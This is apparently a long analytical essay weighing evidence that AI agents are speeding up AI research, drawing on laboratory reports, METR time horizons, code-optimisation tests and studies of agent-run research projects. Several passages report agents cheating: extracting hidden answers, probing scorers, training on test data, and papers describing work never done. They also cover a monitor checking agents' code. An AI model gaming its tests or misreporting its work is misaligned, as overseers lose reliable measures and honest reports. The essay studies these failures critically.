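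The hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI used for internal coding is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting or final share. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.02% to 2% or from 0.5% to 50%. The budget-based estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that a laboratory at 2% would be far from self-sustaining acceleration, while one at 50% might be close. They name the division of R&D spending between people, data, experiments and running AI as one of the biggest unknowns that laboratories could resolve.

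OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Help Net Security notes that the increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with more available compute. With more compute, researchers could have run more experiments even without agents.

#### What OpenAI's researchers say about AI's contribution

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff would do as well as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). That is within METR's range for the value of technical workers' output and well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. The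 question is hypothetical, though it may be easier to imagine losing colleagues than to judge one's own productivity. Some respondents may also have assumed they would lose the least productive members of the team.

OpenAI also asked who had come up with the main ideas behind its latest models, a question more relevant to recursive self-improvement than counts of agents or dollars. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was human but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all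 the ideas they named.

These accounts suggest that AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as labour in at least one part of model development. But there are only a few of them, and they rely on researchers' memories of conversations in which it can be hard to tell whose idea something was. A researcher may forget that Codex suggested an idea she later developed, or credit Codex with an idea that was already in her question.

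### Is AI's progress on real research tasks flat?

Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks OpenAI's data show that AI is much worse at real research than benchmarks suggest. In September, he examined a chart of how often OpenAI's models completed research tasks of different lengths between January and July in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that they reached 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that results in July were similar to those for the whole period, so seven months of new models had made little difference on this measure.

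On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizons of OpenAI's newer models on METR's tasks, and got about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These estimates are 16 and 44 times the 15-minute horizon he found for work at OpenAI. He accepts that the tasks differ, but considers the gap too large for that to explain.

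Naam returned to the question in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's new data and a similar chart from Google. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

This can be true even though OpenAI reports that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, because the two results describe different parts of the same curve. An agent can fail at a short task for reasons largely unrelated to its length, such as an ambiguous request or a broken tool. If 12% of all tasks fail for such reasons, an agent has to complete 91% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80 / 0.88). A better model may then improve a great deal on long tasks while the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time increases little.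 Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment for these failures, and he says that uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his conclusions much.

The trend looks very different on long tasks. Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had more than doubled. In October, success fell by 11 points when task length doubled. If it fell by as much again, agents would have succeeded on about 24% of eight-to-sixteen-hour tasks, roughly their March rate on tasks a quarter as long. That would mean two doublings in seven months, about as fast as the recent trend on METR's benchmark. This estimate goes beyond the published task lengths, and changes in what researchers delegate could account for some of the rise. Still, it is a good reason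 not to describe progress on real research as flat.

Which success rate matters most depends on how the laboratory uses its agents. Naam points out that a fully autonomous system has to link many tasks together. If ten steps must all succeed and each has an 80% chance, the whole sequence works only about 11% of the time, unless the system can notice and repair its own failures.

A person who checks each result can benefit from much less reliable agents. Suppose a task would take her 180 minutes, checking an agent's attempt takes 30, and she does the task herself if the attempt fails. With a success rate of 23%, she spends about 169 minutes per task on average, which saves her 11 minutes. With 46%, she spends about 127 minutes and saves 53. The doubling that OpenAI reported could therefore matter a great deal to its researchers even though the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's evidence strongly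 supports the claim that these agents are far from running AI research alone, but it does little to show that they aren't speeding it up.

### Who controls the evidence

Outsiders can debate OpenAI's figures because OpenAI published success rates by month and by length of task. Naam says Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality, which he calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

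Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for a description of a new training method, but less convincing for figures such as the number of tasks in a sample or how often a human grader agrees with Claude. Those figures would help readers judge a score without helping competitors much.

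The companies also have a financial interest in the results. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on Wall Street during this period, and investors may pay more for a company whose product seems to be building its own successor. But some incentives favour low scores. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk from automated R&D, so a low estimate suited it better. High scores in September supported both its commercial case and Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Readers therefore cannot safely assume that every published figure is too high, or correct them all by the same amount.

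The laboratories have these conflicts of interest, but no independent figures exist to replace theirs. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI R&D as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Only the laboratories can see what their agents attempt, how often people step in, and which results go into the next model. If outsiders ignored the laboratories' data, they would have only benchmarks and studies of other companies, which also have limitations.

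Repeated measurements can also be useful when the absolute scores are unreliable. If Anthropic's graders were ten points too generous in both February and August, the error would not affect the rise in the index. This only works if the grader, the definitions and the mix of work stay roughly constant, and at these companies they change quickly. OpenAI's November report, for instance, used an updated method, so a difference between its numbers and September's could come from the method rather than the agents. A laboratory could avoid this confusion by running the old and new methods on the same months, or by using the new judge to grade a sample of old sessions.

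The laboratories also publish results that weaken their own claims. Anthropic voluntarily reported that its models won only about 20% of the comparisons when the researcher had chosen well, and OpenAI voluntarily reported that agents succeeded at only a quarter of tasks in one kind of coding. These disclosures make it harder to believe that the companies are inventing progress. But many readers will remember only Anthropic's 64%, which appeared in a chart, and not the 20%, which appeared in a footnote.

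## Fixed tasks: benchmarks and code-optimisation tests

OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's index both depend on which jobs people gave their agents in a given month. A fixed task removes this problem because every model gets the same goal, starting point and scoring. If people attempt the task too, the models' results can be compared with theirs.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it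 4 times as fast.

A training run that took 100 minutes would therefore take about 33 with Opus 4's version, 25 with the researcher's and 2 with Mythos Preview's. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work. That seems fair for a working day's effort, but Anthropic gives no human result for longer periods, and a researcher with a month might speed the code up by well over four times.

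In a footnote, Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Suppose the starting code uses only 1% of a chip's capacity. An agent that makes it 52 times as fast has raised that to 52%, so no later model can even double its speed again by using the chip more fully. If the same agent worked on a company's real training program, which engineers had already tuned to 50% of capacity, it could at most double the speed and might score only 1.3.

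An agent can get past this ceiling by training the model with less arithmetic. That usually takes a new idea about training, while waste in badly written code is often easy to find.

Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative than the multiple. The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4 at speeding up code. It does not show that Mythos Preview is 17 times better, because one discovery can account for a large part of the gap. If one slow step takes 90% of the running time, an agent that overlooks it can make the program at most about 1.1 times as fast, while an agent that removes it makes the program 10 times as fast.

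### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon puts many fixed tasks of different lengths on one scale. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

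Anthropic cites horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles roughly every four months.

A 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can do half of the 12-hour jobs at an AI company. The people METR times are new to the task, like recent hires, and someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. These differences probably explain part of the gap Naam found between METR's benchmark and real work at OpenAI.

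Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal improvements either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after Opus 3 may have come from crossing this range. The later rise to 12 hours would then have taken more improvement than the multiples suggest.

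The suite now has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) released in January take a person eight hours or longer. Once a model completes most of those, few tasks remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half, and METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The results have also become more sensitive to how METR analyses them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

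METR released results from a new set of tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

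### When agents cheat

An agent may find a way to raise its score on a fixed task without doing the work. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests.

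The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. Discarding the attempts doesn't help much, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

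METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three values a robust measure of this model. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do honestly, but it still seems the best of the three rules for AI research. If an agent reports a better training method after looking up the test answers, a laboratory may waste computing power on a method that does not work. The cheating rate can also change with the wording of the instructions, so two laboratories could get different horizons for the same model.

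Bhavsar, in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes similar cheating on other benchmarks. In one where agents build another agent, an entrant wrote a program designed to fail so that its error messages would contain the answers. In another, where agents train a language model, some trained it on the test questions and others downloaded an already trained model. According to Bhavsar, stronger models cheated more often and in subtler ways. If so, scores will become less reliable as models improve, unless test designers also get better at preventing cheating.

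### Autoresearch

In Karpathy's autoresearch project, the agent edits a single file that contains the training program for a small language model. Each trial lasts about five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the change if it lowers the model's test loss and otherwise restores the old version.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that the agent tried around 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20. Together these cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%. Most were small adjustments, such as new values for constants in the training method. Karpathy, who had missed all of them when he tuned the program by hand, called the improvements real, but "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

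With this many attempts, some changes will look better by luck. If a useless change had a 2% chance of lowering the loss, 700 useless changes would produce about 14 false discoveries. The agent kept some changes to the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a run's starting point, and these are unlikely to help on any other run. But Bhavsar reports that the improvements held up on a model with twice as many layers, so luck probably does not explain most of the 11%.

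### The apple-picking model

An agent that gains 11% in two days is unlikely to gain another 11% every two days if a laboratory leaves it running. Cunningham and Shetty explain why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks faster than a person for the same money but can reach only the low branches, whereas a person can reach any apple.

Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. The amounts spent on people and robots are x<sub>H</sub> and x<sub>A</sub>, and r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The share of apples left on the tree is:

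> λ × e^(−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub>)

The first term is the low apples, which both the robot and people can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose there are 100 apples and the robot can reach 30. For each $1,000 spent on it, the robot picks half of the remaining low apples, while a person picks 5% of all the remaining apples for the same amount.

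| Budget | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 22.5 | 10 |
| $4,000 | 28 | 19 |
| $7,000 | 30 | 30 |
| $14,000 | 30 | 51 |

The robot is three times as productive as the person at first, but at a budget of about $7,000 each, they pick the same number of apples. If that budget doubles, the person picks 21 more apples and the robot picks almost no more. A laboratory with these numbers should spend about $2,400 on the robot and the rest on people, because after that $2,400, another dollar buys more apples from a person than from the robot.

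In many economic models, AI makes every hour of research more productive, so a better AI model permanently raises the pace of progress. In the apple-picking model, a new AI model instead gives a one-time jump. People then keep picking the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before, until an AI model with a longer reach arrives.

Each jump can still contribute to the next if the apples make the robot taller. Suppose a new model reaches 10 more apples, and the improvements they represent let the next model reach another 12. The jumps then grow with each model, even without human help. If the 10 apples let the next model reach only 8 more, the jumps shrink. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that the outcome depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach, which nobody has measured.

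They describe the model as a simplification. It leaves out both the limited supply of chips for experiments and the ways AI helps people do their own research. It also assumes that a person's discovery never leads to new discoveries that an agent could make. In reality, a new language model design brings many new settings to tune, and agents are good at tuning them.

### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress, $7,000 in the example. In July, METR estimated this horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

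METR first estimated how much human work it took to speed up training. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken about 142 hours in total. Those records had made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% took 14 hours. METR also had an AI judge estimate the effort behind every contribution, then raised the judge's estimates to match what the contributors had reported. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

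METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. At the wage METR used, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, which is less than either estimate Cunningham and Shetty gave in a note in the spring. They suggested in one place that agents could contribute the equivalent of about a week of professional work on such problems, and in another about a month.

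Agents working alone have so far had little effect on this contest, since METR puts the total value of human work on it at about $250,000. But the estimate of $3,300 is very uncertain. If people needed $1,000 to gain 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120; if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The range for GPT-5.5 is similarly wide.

The experiment may have underestimated the agents. The starting program already included improvements by earlier agents, so some of the easiest gains had already been made. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost in most runs, partly because METR's setup encouraged agents to run too many, though METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have changed the horizons dramatically. Newer models also kept finding improvements as they spent thousands of dollars, though each doubling of the budget brought only roughly the same gain.

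The quality of the improvements supports the opposite conclusion. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that exploited the exact target, such as freezing part of the model once its loss was within about 0.001 of the goal. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", but particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data.

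METR also had to rule out gains from memory and cheating. It first started the agents from a record set in 2024, but Claude Opus 4.7 applied improvements that it recognised from later records, so METR did not use those runs as evidence. After agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task, METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that the agents could not edit. Without such precautions, a benchmark could show a large gain even if the agent had discovered nothing.

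As the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, the human effort behind each 1% gain stayed about the same, although economic models usually assume that ideas get harder to find. METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range. The contributors it interviewed said that their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas became scarcer, and these two effects may have cancelled out.

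### What fixed tasks leave out

In all of these tests, someone else has chosen what to improve and how to measure it, so they leave out much of what Anthropic calls research taste. METR tested a little of it in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer projects in which agents choose their own hypotheses and experiments test this ability better than any optimisation task.

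Feedback is also unusually fast and cheap in these tests. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so METR could repeat each promising result more than 40 times to separate real gains from noise. A change to how a company trains its largest models may need millions of dollars of computing power to test, so an agent cannot try 700 such changes. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to find less improvement in the first and largest stage of training than in work such as improving prompts, where trials are cheap.

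An improvement also has to work on much larger models. Muon, a training method that human contributors developed for the speedrun, cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models with as many as a trillion parameters. By contrast, two of the agents' contributions to the speedrun gained around 1% each from standard programming techniques. The maintainer thought the tuning of settings in METR's experiment would be less useful for other models. Agents may therefore be improving mainly in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities.

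Anthropic's argument that most AI progress is incremental addresses some of these objections, and the speedrun supports it. From early 2025 to April 2026, contributors cut the training time by 57%, and no single change accounted for more than 8%. Small gains can also be valuable at a large company. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's report that its AlphaEvolve agent made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity through better scheduling.

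But a small improvement can still be hard to find. The contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." One record took about 20 hours of exploration and a few hours of tuning. Agents are already good at tuning, and they could also take over much of the exploration wherever they can use a quick, reliable score to decide which ideas to drop. The strength of Anthropic's reply therefore depends on how much of a frontier laboratory's work has such a score.

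## Research carried out by AI agents, and its quality

Several recent studies gave AI agents whole research projects, lasting days instead of minutes, and judged the findings. In some studies, agents did better than experienced researchers, but in others, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The agents did best when they could check each idea against a score.

### Projects with a score

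In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). People will face a similar problem if they ever have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

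> gap recovered = (strong model trained with the method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The budgets were roughly similar if the two people worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, which would put their week at about $17,000, excluding computing. But the agents were also free to invent new methods, so the study does not show how much two people could have recovered with new methods of their own.

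Anthropic calls this the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. People still chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different broad starting direction. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten common kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, invented facts and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models. Each test took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

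The score combined three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, and a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's general abilities. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents reduced all ten behaviours, closing 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The improvements held up on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

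### Comparing agents with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and received 30 that covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents tested roughly 150 methods for each behaviour, and the comparison used the best one. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

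For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. If they spread their 150 tests evenly over 48 hours, they had tried about 27 methods by then. On those four behaviours, the best of a handful of untested human ideas therefore did about as well as the best of the agents' first two dozen or so.

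Averages can also understate how well the people did. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that one person's untested idea closed around two thirds of the gap.

The agents' advantage was that they could test far more ideas at low cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the GPU, while they paid researchers $150 an hour. They suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. The results support this use better than they support replacing researchers with agents.

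In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents needed people to choose a direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the April study, where human directions helped. One possible reason is that the agents could improve on good published methods for these behaviours, so exploring widely mattered less. For example, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing excessive agreement with users relied on the same published technique.

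Both groups of agents drew on human ideas, because they read the same research literature. The agents closed 29% of the gap with the literature review and 21% without it, but Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

### Gaming the score

The agents in the April study also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct and used that answer instead of learning from the weak model. On programming questions, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. They also tested the programs by running them, which made the weak model's supervision unnecessary.

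Some agents used the scoring system to discover the correct answers, by submitting their predictions twice with only one prediction changed and comparing the scores. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever one happened to score highest.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues had used the chat task for their main result because it was harder to game, but lucky starting points and repeated submissions could have raised scores there too. These effects may have inflated the 97% somewhat, but they seem unlikely to explain most of the rise from 23%.

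The August study had stronger safeguards. The agents never saw the test questions, and an AI monitor had to approve their code before each run. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the checker was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

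### From small models to real ones

In the April study, the best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's judgements, which the method depends on. If so, someone would still have to find that way before the method was of any use to Anthropic.

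Chen and colleagues tested a case closer to a model improving its own successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to train, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's training for good behaviour. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

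This experiment is good evidence that an AI model can do useful work on a stronger one. But Chen and colleagues judged the result by the same score Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, which came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with many problems outside the ten categories. Better behaviour does not make Opus 4.8 better at research, so the experiment covers only part of the feedback loop.

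### Projects without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that in most tests of automated research, agents try to improve their score on a fixed metric. They put the April study in this category, although Anthropic calls it open-ended. A researcher also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when an approach has failed.

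To test these skills, they used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave agents a central question from each paper and asked the original authors to review the results. One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate, without knowing the correct answers.

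The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for GPUs. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice about the research. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They did better at engineering than most of the collaborators had predicted. Before the study, nine of 11 expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

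The original authors scored the resulting papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

In the detector paper, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap", though he agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work. The experiments were therefore informative, but they proved less than the agent claimed.

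The other agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing approaches, but chose one after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. More money would probably not have helped, because the reviewers mainly criticised the choice of data and experiments.

The study covers only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. One of the five used GPT-5.6 Sol on the detector question and had many of the same problems. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this bias.

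The study also had no human comparison. The original papers took months of work, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days. A capable person might not have produced a publishable paper in that time either. The study therefore shows that the agents' research was poor, but not how much worse it was than a person's would have been.

An earlier study had similar results with weaker models. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to produce four machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three of the four attempts failed. In one, the training run timed out after 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one.

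The fourth attempt produced a paper that was accepted by an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. Three of the four reviewers were AI models. People helped select the idea, noticed faulty output that the agents missed, and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft.

The two studies suggest that agents' engineering improved faster than their judgement. The older agents often failed to build the experiment they had planned, while the newer ones built theirs but drew poor conclusions. Trehan and Chopra's agents declared success when experiments had failed, whereas those in the later study added so many qualifications that reviewers struggled to tell what they had found. The two studies used different questions and software, so better models may not be the only reason for the change.

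A larger study outside AI research also found serious problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The scientists also listed the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 projects, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

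In 114 cases the paper failed an honesty check, most often because it described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing on 11 of 15 papers, but it also graded all the papers, so its lead may be partly due to favouring its own style. The check was strict, since a paper that failed any single item failed the whole check.

### Does a score explain the difference?

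The studies differ in what the agents could learn while they were working.

| Study | Models | Projects | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 problem | Unlimited scores | 97% of the gap recovered |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 behaviours | A score for each approved method | All ten reduced |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, with one check on GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 questions | Comments and grades from AI reviewers | Both papers rejected |
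| Trehan and Chopra | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 4 ideas | AI checks of the output | 1 paper accepted |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra | 15 follow-ups | Agents' own checks against a list of conditions | No paper met every condition |

Agents did well when a program could quickly check whether an idea had worked. Poor judgement matters much less in these cases. If only one idea in 20 is any good, an agent with a reliable score can try all 20 and keep the best. Without a reliable score, it has to decide which idea deserves more work and whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small.

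Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both the scored problems and the unpublished questions, so a difference between models cannot explain why one study went so much better. But the scored problems were easier in ways besides having a score. They had short experiments and many published methods to build on, and an agent could succeed by improving on the starting model, whereas the unpublished questions required a paper good enough for a leading conference. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to give agents the same question with and without one.

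Some results do not fit the simple explanation. The agents working on unpublished questions did have a kind of score, because an AI reviewer graded their drafts. Over as many as 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by qualifying and narrowing their claims. They could tell from a low grade that the paper was weak, but not which new experiment would improve it, and rewriting a paragraph was much easier than starting again.

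The AI reviewers' grades were also unreliable. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. No good paper went through the process, so nobody knows whether the stricter reviewer could have recognised one.

Lee and colleagues' results show that a clear standard is not enough either. Their agents knew every condition in advance but had to judge for themselves whether they had met it, and they were often too lenient. An agent seems to need a score that it can obtain repeatedly and cannot easily inflate through lenient judgment.

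Papers that passed peer review are the most direct challenge, since agents wrote them without any such score. Kirgis and colleagues describe two examples. A paper by Sakana's AI Scientist received review scores high enough for acceptance at a 2025 workshop, and the main programme of a leading language-research conference accepted a paper by a system called Zochi, though people helped prepare that manuscript.

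Accepted papers do not show how often AI agents produce work that passes peer review. Sakana submitted three papers by its system and one passed, but developers need not report their failures. If a weak paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, a company that submits ten has about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

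### Research taste in finished projects

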